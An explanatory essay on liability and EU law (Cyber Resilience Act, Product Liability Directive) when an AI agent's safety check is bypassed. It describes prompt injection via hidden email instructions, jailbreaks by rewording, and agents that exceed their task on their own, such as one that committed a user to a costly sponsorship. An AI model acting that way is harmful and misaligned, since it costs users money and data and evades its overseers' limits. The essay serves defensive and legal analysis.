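# Who is liable when an AI agent's built-in safety check is bypassed

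## The parties, the safety check and the ways it is bypassed

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or moving money, as well as producing text. The companies that make agents fit them with safety checks. Many of these checks are themselves AI models, or are habits trained into the model that does the work. The checks sometimes fail, and someone loses money or files. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for that loss. If a fraudster caused it, the fraudster owes the money, but often the victim cannot find the fraudster or the fraudster cannot pay. In practice, the dispute is therefore among the companies that made and sold the agent, the business that deployed it, and the person who used it.

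### Who controls what

The chain begins with the model provider, which trains the underlying model and supplies it to others. An agent vendor builds a product on that model and sells it. Sometimes the vendor and provider are the same company. A deployer is an organisation that uses an agent in its own business, and a user is the person who gives the agent its task. Some victims are outside this chain. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. That customer hadn't bought an agent or agreed to any terms, and couldn't have prevented the loss.

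The provider controls the model's training and decides which checks ship with it. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model offered under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The vendor chooses the agent's tools, its default permissions, any additional checks and when it stops to ask. The deployer decides which accounts and records to connect and who watches the logs. A consumer using the agent at home has similar but more limited control, such as refusing it access to her bank or keeping a backup.

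National cybersecurity agencies divide the work in a similar way. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author, and its partners direct their advice on secure design mainly to developers, and their advice on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. They also warn that this division can be hard to apply after the fact. If several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, fragmented logs may make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. Openly published models make liability harder still to assign, because a business can build an agent on one and run it on a cloud company's machines. Axios asks who should pay if that agent harms another company, but reports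 no answer.

In a hypothetical case, a consumer buys an AI assistant from a vendor, which runs it on another company's model. She gives it access to her email, photo storage and bank account. The assistant deletes her family photographs, which a recovery firm restores for €1,500, and sends €4,000 to a stranger, so she loses €5,500 in total. The product's built-in safety check should have stopped both actions. This version of the case has no deployer, and the user is also the victim.

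### A probable answer and a certain one

Here, a safeguard is a built-in safety check that relies on a model's judgement to refuse or block harmful actions. It can be a trained refusal, where the provider trains the model on examples until it tends to decline certain requests. It can also be a classifier, a separate model that scores what the agent is reading or is about to do and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. In either form, the result is an estimate. Somebody has to set the threshold, and a stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety report, acknowledges this tradeoff. The company temporarily chose a wider margin against misuse of the model's hacking skills while it works to reduce false alarms.

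Ordinary software enforces a fixed limit, whatever the model decides. If the assistant has no credentials for the bank account, no email can trick it into making a payment. If the storage service keeps deleted files for a month and the assistant has no right to purge them, the photographs can be restored free of charge during that month. The limit is certain to hold only if the enforcing software is sound. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that in July 2026 several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

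Fixed limits are too blunt to handle everything. Paying a plumber and paying a thief are the same technical operation, and a consumer who wants her assistant to pay the plumber has to give it the power to pay. Telling the two apart takes judgement, so vendors leave that to a model. A middle ground is to add controls such as a list of approved payees, a cap on each transfer, and a rule that a human confirms anything irreversible. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records, and say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Their general advice is stricter: organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant with a consumer's bank login is well outside that limit.

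### How often the check fails

The hardest failure to prevent is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why by comparing it with an older attack on databases, in which a hostile entry in a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database treats commands and stored data as different things, so software can keep them apart. A language model makes no such distinction. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so an instruction from the owner and an instruction buried in a stranger's email arrive in the same form. Training and filters can make the model more likely to follow the owner's instructions, but they cannot make it separate instructions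 from data as a database does.

In his NCSC article of December 2025, David C concluded that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated and that organisations should treat it as a residual risk. He would focus on fixed limits on what the system can do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The joint guidance of May 2026 is milder in tone, but states only that controls on an agent's inputs "can partially mitigate" many common risks. Six months after the NCSC article, a researcher at OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes software security standards, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

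Measured failure rates are low and falling, though they vary considerably between tests. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. The attempts covered 41 simulated tasks, such as sorting email or fixing code. In most tasks, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its closing message gave the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole preceding conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, an advantage that few real attackers have, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, and not as a forecast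 of how often agents go wrong in daily use. Concealment still matters for liability, because a consumer whose assistant reports a tidy inbox may learn about the €4,000 from her bank statement, weeks after anyone could have recalled the payment.

Newer models resist prompt injection better, and added safeguards account for much of the gain. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, 31.5% of attempts on the web-browsing agent succeeded without the additional safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against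 Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported.

Zero failures in 129 trials is a strong result, but by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in scenarios like those tested. When Anthropic's best browser agent had a failure rate of around 1%, the company wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk".

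Jailbreaks, in which the user's own instructions get past the safeguard, show a similar trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated more than 30 leading models since late 2023. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reports that its testers found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they tried. Finding such a jailbreak took about 40 times more expert effort for one model than for another released six months earlier. But that improvement was in biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found that protection varies hugely between providers and types of request, so it is weak evidence of how well a household assistant protects a bank account.

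One consumer can easily ignore a 0.5% chance of a successful attack. But suppose a vendor has 100,000 customers and each meets one competent attack a year. At 0.5%, the vendor should expect about 500 successful attacks annually, and if each costs as much as the attack on the consumer above, the total is €2.75 million. These numbers are only illustrative, but they bear on who pays because a vendor in this position can be fairly sure that some customers will lose their photographs, even though it cannot know which ones.

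### Four ways past the check

A bypass is any event in which an action the safeguard was meant to stop goes ahead. The consumer loses €5,500 however the bypass happens, but whose conduct a court would examine depends on how it happened.

In a prompt injection, the stranger who receives the money sends the consumer an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads it while sorting her inbox, the classifier scores it as harmless, and the assistant carries out the deletion and the transfer. The consumer did nothing unusual. The vendor and the provider did not want this either, but they chose to let an agent with payment powers read mail from anybody. David C relays a simple design rule against this: while a model is processing material from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party would have.

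In a jailbreak, the consumer bypasses the check herself. Suppose she wants to free up storage and pay an invoice quickly. The assistant keeps refusing because the payee looks suspicious and the deletion is large, so she rewords her instructions until it stops refusing. The invoice is fake, and the deleted folder held the only copies of the photographs. She has at least contributed to her own loss, although she might argue that the check was inadequate if she could talk the assistant out of it in five minutes. If the photographs and the money belonged to her sister, who shares the account, the sister would be an injured outsider with a possible claim against her as well as against the companies.

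Sometimes an agent bypasses the check without any human prompting it to. The consumer asks the assistant to clear space and settle her bills. The assistant meets the check, reaches the same result by a route the check does not cover, wipes the photographs because they are the largest files, and pays a stranger whose name resembles the plumber's. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives". Later, in October 2026, US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, as Townsend reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026), though "rogue" can also describe an agent that an attacker has taken over. Providers are working on the problem, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent ones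 to take hard-to-reverse actions or overstep the boundaries it has been given.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a newspaper report of a real incident similar to the invented one. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the legally important fact is the point at which the agent went beyond its task, because Heyneman had authorised it to seek access but not to commit him to a major payment. A log of the exchange would show whether the agent ever asked him to approve the sponsorship.

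The last possibility is that a company switched the check off. For example, a vendor might respond to complaints about false alarms with an update that disables the payment check, and the next routine error then goes through. A company can have good reasons to run a model without its checks, such as testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Switching off a check is easier to defend when another safeguard, such as real isolation, replaces it.

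The legal position changes again if the victim is a business. Suppose a two-person photography studio uses the assistant, the lost pictures are portraits of its clients' families, and the €4,000 leaves the business account after a prompt injection. The studio is now a deployer, and some of the rules that protect a private individual do not protect a firm, even a small one.

### The routes to liability

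The consumer would first look to her contract with the vendor. She can claim if the assistant falls short of what the vendor promised or of what consumer law requires of such a sale. The vendor's terms will probably try to cap or exclude its liability, but consumer law may override some of those limits. She usually has no contract with the model provider, which dealt only with the vendor, so any money from the provider has to be recovered under its agreement with the vendor. The bumped customer in the Australian gym has no contract with anyone who made the agent.

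Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It needs no contract, but the victim has to prove both the carelessness and its link to the loss. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, expects negligence to be the main test for AI makers under current US law, with plaintiffs having to find fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult while nobody has settled what reasonable practice is. Foreseeability is also hard to show, since no vendor could have predicted this particular email. Yao notes that some scholars think courts can instead ask whether failures of the general kind were foreseeable, and the published failure rates suggest that they were. Yao replies that this may establish a duty of care but does not show how to divide the fault between several parties. The €4,000 is also pure economic loss, meaning loss of money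 that does not follow from injury or damage to property, and many courts are reluctant to award it in negligence.

Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for certain kinds of harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people may expect. The consumer would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to connect the defect to her loss. Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to treat AI makers this strictly under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. In Europe, by contrast, a product liability directive makes it easier from December 2026 to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

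In public enforcement, a regulator or prosecutor brings the case instead of the victim. Regulators can fine companies under the EU's AI Act, for instance for failing to disclose certain AI interactions, and US state attorneys general can use existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws. A fine can change how a vendor designs its next product, but the money normally goes to the state, so the consumer doesn't get her €5,500 back unless the authority also secures compensation for her.

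These routes can overlap, and more than one company can be liable for the same loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which then divide the loss among themselves. This helps the consumer a lot because she doesn't have to work out whether the model or the vendor's software failed to block the email.

Moral blame is a separate question from liability. It depends on what people knew, intended and could have done, while liability also serves to compensate victims and give companies a reason to be careful. Under strict liability, a vendor that took every sensible precaution may owe money even though it did nothing wrong, while the thief who is to blame may never pay. As for the assistant, Yao declines to treat AI systems as co-agents in the full moral or legal sense. Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed,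 modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

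## Vulnerability: what the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires of the maker

A company that sells software in the European Union must meet security rules even if its product never harms anyone. For an AI assistant, the most important of these rules are in the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The Act requires makers of connected products to build them securely, fix their weaknesses for years after the sale, and report attacks. The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and nearly everything else applies from 11 December 2027.

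On 27 July 2026 the European Commission published guidance, C(2026) 5252, on how it interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, but the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use the guidance to interpret it consistently, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

### Is a bypassable safeguard a vulnerability?

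The Act defines three categories of vulnerability, each narrower than the last, and gives the maker a duty for each. The maker must handle every vulnerability, defined as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. It must not launch a product with an exploitable vulnerability it knows about, meaning one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". It must report any actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that someone with malicious intent has used it against a system without the owner's permission.

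Prompt injection fits all three definitions fairly easily. An assistant that sometimes follows instructions hidden in a stranger's email has a susceptibility, even if nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The thief is an adversary, sorting an inbox is an ordinary operating condition, and the consumer never gave permission. The definition concerns the product, and this product was supposed to block the transfer. That answers a vendor who objects that the model is working normally because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. CMS's *AI in every product*, a law firm's note on the Act, goes further and attributes the weakness to the vendor's own work, because with commercial models it typically arises when a business integrates the model into its product, not within the model.

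A jailbreak is harder to classify. The consumer who rewords her instructions until the assistant pays a fake invoice is using her own account and means no harm, and the fraudster who sent the invoice deceived her, not the assistant, so nobody has actively exploited a vulnerability. The assistant may still have one, because the definition depends on the product, not on this event. If five minutes of rewording gets a suspicious payment through, a thief who picks up her unlocked phone can do the same.

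A malicious user might also jailbreak an agent to attack somebody else. The Act's preamble includes security breaches that affect people other than the maker's users, which favours treating such an attack as active exploitation. The requirement that the attacker lacked the system owner's permission is hard to apply here, because the attacker may own the device and hold the account. But if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor owns at least that part of the system, and its terms presumably forbid the attack. Other jailbreaks, such as coaxing a model into writing an offensive poem, have little to do with cybersecurity because they don't compromise anyone's data or money.

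When an agent bypasses the check unprompted, no adversary is involved. The Act takes the term "cyber threat" from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines it broadly enough to include any potential event that could damage systems or harm their users. Under that definition, an assistant prone to wiping photographs by mistake could have a vulnerability. A vendor could plausibly object that only someone, rather than an event, can "exploit" a flaw. Either way, the mistake itself is not active exploitation, which requires a malicious actor. The underlying flaw could still matter, because a thief may be able to bypass the check the same way the assistant did.

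### When the assistant counts as a product

The Act applies to a "product with digital elements", meaning software or hardware together with certain remote processing that supports it. Such a product is covered if the maker supplies it commercially on the EU market and its intended or foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network. An assistant that reads email and moves money has that connection. A free assistant can still count as commercial, for instance if the vendor requires personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility.

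Whether the Act covers software depends partly on how the consumer gets it. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, quotes the Commission's position that software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses "is not, on that basis alone, a product with digital elements". According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act covers browser extensions and apps that users install on their phones. It does not cover a web application that users reach only through a browser, unless the application supports the functions of another covered product.

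So the Act covers the consumer's assistant if she downloaded the vendor's app, but probably not if she uses it only on the vendor's website. The thief's email works equally well in both cases. This is a serious gap for AI agents, many of which run on the vendor's servers. It may matter less if the vendor offers both versions and runs them on the same servers, since improvements made for the app would reach the website too.

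Assistants offered only through a website can still fall under another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive on the security of networks and information systems, which covers cloud services run by medium-sized and larger companies. NIS 2 deals with how a company manages its security risks, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act sets requirements for each product. Some remote services fall under both laws, and the Cybersecurity Coalition, which speaks for industry, complains in *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* that the Commission has not resolved the overlap.

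### Whose product is the model?

Even when the consumer installs an app, the model usually runs somewhere else. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by a security-testing firm, sets out the Commission's test for whether remote processing is part of the product:

1. The processing happens at a distance.
2. Without it, the product could not perform one of its functions, which need not be a core function.
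3. The maker designed and developed the software, or someone else did so under the maker's responsibility.

A remote model that decides which emails to answer and which bills to pay clearly operates at a distance and is necessary to the product, so whether it counts as part of the product depends on who developed it. If the vendor trained the model itself, the model and any classifiers the vendor built to screen its actions are part of the product, and the vendor must make all of them meet the Act's requirements.

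If the vendor rents the model from another company, the answer is probably different. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) defines software developed "under the responsibility" of the maker as software built solely for that maker, to its specifications, which it owns rather than licenses. A general-purpose model offered to thousands of customers doesn't meet that definition. The draft treats such services much like bought-in components, so the vendor must assess the risks they bring and guard against them in its own product. SCHUTZWERK reads the final guidance the same way for a generic storage service.

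One example in the draft resembles an AI assistant. A bank's app includes a customer-support chat that another company built and runs. The chat service is not part of the bank's product, but an attacker could use it to impersonate the bank or deliver malicious content. The bank must take precautions in its own app, such as isolating the chat from core banking functions and controlling what data flows between them. For an assistant built on a model that another company runs, the equivalent would be to keep the part that reads strangers' email separate from the part that can make payments.

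A vendor can also download an openly published model and run it on rented servers. The software the vendor writes to run the model is then its own remote processing, and the model is a component it has chosen. CMS thinks it makes little legal difference to a business whether it integrates a commercial service or an open model. In both cases, whoever markets the finished product under its own name is the manufacturer.

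The Act thus places its main duties on the agent vendor, even if the model provider trained in the refusal that failed. A provider that only offers remote access to its model isn't supplying a product in the Act's sense, although it is the manufacturer of any apps it sells. A provider that sells a downloadable model for others to build into their products may also be a manufacturer, because the Act covers components sold separately. But the Act defines software as computer code, and a model consists largely of numerical weights, so it is debatable whether the Act applies to them. The Act does not treat an open-source model as being on the market if its publisher gives it away and makes no money from it.

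The photography studio doesn't become a manufacturer just by using the assistant. It could become one if it substantially altered the assistant and supplied the altered version to others. CMS regards fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as a strong sign of substantial alteration.

### What the vendor must do before launch

Under the Act, the maker must first assess the product's cybersecurity risks in writing, covering both its intended use and other uses the maker can reasonably foresee. The product must then have a level of security appropriate to those risks. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of the guidance, the maker cannot base that level on its own costs, commercial strategy or tolerance for risk. If the available precautions don't adequately address a risk, the maker may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

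That rule is demanding for prompt injection, which may never be fully preventable. The vendor with 100,000 customers and about 500 successful attacks a year can't decide that the losses are acceptable because the assistant is popular. If better filters don't reduce the risk enough, it may have to cap transfers or remove the assistant's ability to pay strangers. It also can't easily pass the problem to customers. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a maker that tells customers to use a product only on trusted networks, a warning that can't replace a login on the control interface. A line in the assistant's terms telling users to beware of suspicious emails looks similarly weak, because the assistant is meant to read the emails for them.

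The Act also lists security properties that a product must have where the risk assessment shows they are relevant. The product must protect data and commands against changes the user has not authorised, limit the openings available to attackers, and reduce the damage when an incident happens. It must also record relevant activity, such as changes to data, unless the user opts out. Fixed limits, such as delaying deletions and requiring confirmation of payments to new recipients, are an obvious way to reduce the damage from an incident.

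The Act requires secure settings by default, so a vendor can't ship the assistant with payment confirmation switched off and leave customers to find the setting in a menu. The Act allows an exception when a maker and a business customer agree to one for a tailor-made product. The photography studio bought the standard assistant, so it should get the same secure defaults as a household.

The most awkward requirement for agent vendors is to launch without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". In its draft, the European Commission counts a vulnerability as known if it appears in a major public database, the maker found it in its own tests, or a researcher reported it privately. Prominent press coverage can also be enough. Vendors know that prompt injection sometimes works on their agents, and several publish how often it does. Read literally, the requirement might prevent anyone from selling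 an agent that reads email.

The Commission avoids that result by calling the duty risk-based. The maker may consider how severe a vulnerability is, how easily attackers could exploit it and what harm would follow. The draft also distinguishes vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit in practice from those that can be exploited only in a laboratory. Vendors could use this distinction to discount some test results. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, for example, contestants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But a household assistant is exposed to real attackers every day, and some can try many times.

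A sensible reading would treat the general tendency to obey hidden instructions as a remaining risk that the vendor must contain, and a particular attack that reliably works on this assistant as a known exploitable vulnerability that the vendor must block or limit the effects of before launch. Neither the Act nor the Commission gives a maximum failure rate. Technical standards might supply one, and a product that meets a standard officially recognised by the EU is presumed to comply with the Act. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not recognised any such standard under the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Whether a 0.5% failure rate is good enough is therefore an open question, and the answer ought to depend on how much money the assistant can move without asking.

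### Choosing and watching the model

A vendor that uses someone else's components must take care that they don't compromise the product. Depending on the risk, this can mean checking for the CE mark (the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules), looking at the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. For a rented model, the extra tests are probably the most useful, because prompt injection results vary so much with the surrounding safeguards that a provider's published score is a poor guide to how another company's product will perform.

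Open models can also contain malicious code. CMS describes research that found around 100 models on one large repository that ran malicious code when loaded. It also describes a technique that hides such code from the repository's scanners. A vendor that skips its own checks could give an attacker access to its systems before the assistant reads any email.

Models also change after the product's maker has chosen them. CMS warns that a provider's update can suddenly undermine a product's security assumptions. The Commission's draft suggests that makers negotiate security guarantees with their suppliers and ask for notice of changes. If a change makes the model easier to deceive, the maker may have to add its own safeguards or switch suppliers.

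### What the vendor must do after launch

The vendor must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. This includes fixing them without delay, normally providing security updates free of charge, and running a process for outsiders to report problems. If the weakness is in the model, the vendor must also tell the model's provider. The vendor must test the product regularly, and Orrick notes that repeating the same tests is not enough, because the vendor has to consider whether new threats call for new ones. This requirement suits prompt injection, because testing a model on last year's attacks may mainly show that it has learned to recognise them.

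A vendor can retrain a model or add a filter to fix a vulnerability, but the same attack may work again in different words. Removing one of the agent's permissions or requiring confirmation before it acts is often more reliable. The Act allows such fixes because it requires vulnerabilities to be remedied "in relation to the risks".

An update can also make the product less secure, for instance by switching off the payment check. Under the Act, an update that increases the cybersecurity risk can be a "substantial modification". The law then treats the updated assistant as a new product, and the vendor must assess its compliance again before supplying it. Of the four ways to bypass the check, this one leaves the vendor with the weakest defence, because the vendor removed the protection itself.

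Substantial modification also matters for older products. An assistant launched before 11 December 2027 is subject to the reporting duties, but the other requirements apply only if the vendor substantially modifies it on or after that date. Agent vendors add features so often that many products will probably meet this condition soon. Even then, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition, the vendor has to bring only the modified part into compliance. However, the Commission says in its draft that a major change to a third party's cloud service should not count as a substantial modification of the product that uses it. An old assistant might therefore receive a completely new model from its provider and still avoid the main requirements.

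### Reporting within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days

The vendor must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. The deadlines start when the vendor becomes aware of the exploitation. The Commission interprets "aware" as reasonably certain after a prompt initial assessment.

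Suppose the consumer complains about the missing €4,000. At 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, the vendor's engineers become reasonably certain that a hidden instruction caused the payment. The vendor must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available. If one is ready on 20 January, the final report is due by 3 February. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the platform does not yet record when a company became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the vendor will need its own records to show that it met the deadlines.

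The vendor must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the harm. This may be the most valuable part of the procedure for other customers. They may not learn of an attack from the assistant, so a quick warning might be their only chance to act while their bank can still recall a payment.

Several events do not trigger the duty to report. A researcher's good-faith demonstration of an attack does not, because the researcher is not a malicious actor. SCHUTZWERK reports that the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, does not regard a published attack method as active exploitation unless someone has observed its use. Addleshaw Goddard explains that if criminals exploit a rented model in another company's product, a vendor using the same model need not report until they exploit it in the vendor's own product, though the vendor must still deal with the weakness.

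The Act does not specify how to count vulnerabilities in a language model. Prompt injection might be one permanent vulnerability, or each new technique might be a separate one. This matters because makers don't have to report exploitation they already knew about before 11 September 2026. If prompt injection is a single vulnerability, a maker that had seen one real attack before that date could claim that it never has to report another. Counting each technique separately fits the Act's purpose better, but a maker facing hundreds of attacks a year would have to decide which ones used a new technique.

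Makers must also report severe incidents that affect the security of their product, with a final report due one month after the 72-hour notification. This duty could apply when an agent wipes photographs without any attacker being involved. The Act covers incidents that harm a product's ability to protect important data, and the maker must state in its early warning whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents are accidents. But the preamble describes severe incidents as ones that affect the maker's development, production or maintenance processes, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into an update. On that narrower view, one assistant's mistake in one household would not be reportable, but a faulty update that made thousands of assistants delete files would be much more likely to qualify.

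### Security flaw or model behaviour?

AI companies draw a similar line in their bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. They revise these rules often, but the versions published up to early 2026 generally covered attacks that affected someone other than the attacker. Microsoft's rules treated prompt injection as a vulnerability if it had a security impact on another person. In June 2025 the company added an entry to the public CVE database of vulnerabilities for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract a user's data. Google's AI reward rules of October 2025 similarly covered attacks that made a product act against a victim's account or data, but directed reports of jailbreaks and objectionable content to other channels.

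OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from the security bounty it opened in 2023. In 2026 it added a separate safety bounty that covered prompt injections that could hijack a victim's agent. Anthropic also separated model safety from ordinary security flaws, but in August 2024 it offered rewards for "universal" jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful topics. All four companies therefore had a way to receive reports of serious bypasses, but not all of them called the bypasses security vulnerabilities.

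The Act's definition of a vulnerability applies whatever the company calls the problem. If a researcher shows that an email can make the assistant pay a stranger, the vendor can't avoid its duties by closing the report as "model behaviour". The report may later count against the vendor as evidence that it knew. But if staff who handle complaints about model behaviour don't pass real attacks to the security team, the vendor could miss the 24-hour deadline. Conversely, paying a bounty for a jailbreak doesn't prove that it was a vulnerability in the legal sense, since a company may reward research that the Act doesn't cover.

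### The AI Act's cybersecurity duties

The EU's AI Act adds cybersecurity rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model err. A household assistant that sorts email and pays bills would probably not be high-risk. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a recent amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

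If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, its maker can show that it meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act and documenting this in the declaration of conformity. This doesn't show that the system meets the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements, which matter more when an agent pays the wrong person without having been attacked. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue further guidance on how the two laws interact.

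Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models against attack and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. These are among the few EU security rules that apply directly to the model provider, even if another company sells the assistant.

### Fines, but no compensation

CMS puts the maximum fine under the Cyber Resilience Act at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €50 million. Authorities must consider the gravity of the breach and the size of the company, among other things, and they cannot fine micro or small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines is not among the provisions that apply early, so it seems that authorities cannot fine a vendor under the Act until December 2027, even if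 it breaks the law by failing to report an attack in December 2026.

The consumer receives none of this money, and the Act gives her no claim for her €5,500. From 11 December 2027, consumer organisations will be able to bring representative actions over breaches of the Act that harm consumers collectively, but they will be able to win compensation only under a right in other law. The Act's preamble refers injured people to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, under which a failure to meet mandatory security requirements can help prove that a product was defective.

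## Defect: compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, gives the consumer her best chance of recovering the cost of restoring her photographs. From 9 December 2026, it makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain kinds of harm caused by defective products. The consumer has to show that she suffered damage the Directive covers, that the assistant was defective, and that the defect caused the damage.

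The Directive's articles contain the rules, and numbered recitals in the preamble explain them. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right that the articles don't contain. Several of the passages most useful to people harmed by AI agents are in recitals, so how much weight courts will give them is uncertain.

### Online, free and older assistants

Software is a product under the Directive whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied as an online service (Recital 13). The distinction between an app and a website, which is important under the Cyber Resilience Act, makes no difference here. The consumer has the same claim if she uses the assistant only in her browser, and even if she pays nothing for it, provided the vendor supplies it in the course of business.

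The directive does not treat information as a product, so a chatbot vendor could argue that bad advice is only information, like the text of an e-book. That argument is weaker for an agent that deletes a folder, because recital 13 describes software as able to cause damage "through its execution".

The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the original text, which had put the cutoff at 9 December. National laws based on the previous directive, from 1985, still govern older products.

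It can be hard to tell whether an assistant falls under the Directive or the old rules. The Directive dates a product from its first supply on the EU market, but an assistant may gain customers daily and change every few weeks. If a customer signs up in January 2027 for an assistant launched in 2025, the vendor will presumably argue that the old rules apply. A major update could defeat that argument, because recital 40 treats substantially modified software as newly supplied on the date of the modification. An update that lets an email sorter delete files and make payments would likely qualify, since it changes what the product does and creates new hazards.

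### The photographs, the money and the studio

Article 6 of the Directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The manufacturer owes compensation for all material losses that result from any of these.

The photographs are private data, and recital 20 mentions the cost of restoring data, so the consumer can claim the €1,500 she paid the recovery firm. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, notes that the new rules drop a €500 deduction that applied to property damage, so she can claim the full amount. If she could have restored the photographs free of charge from a backup, she would have had no such loss to claim.

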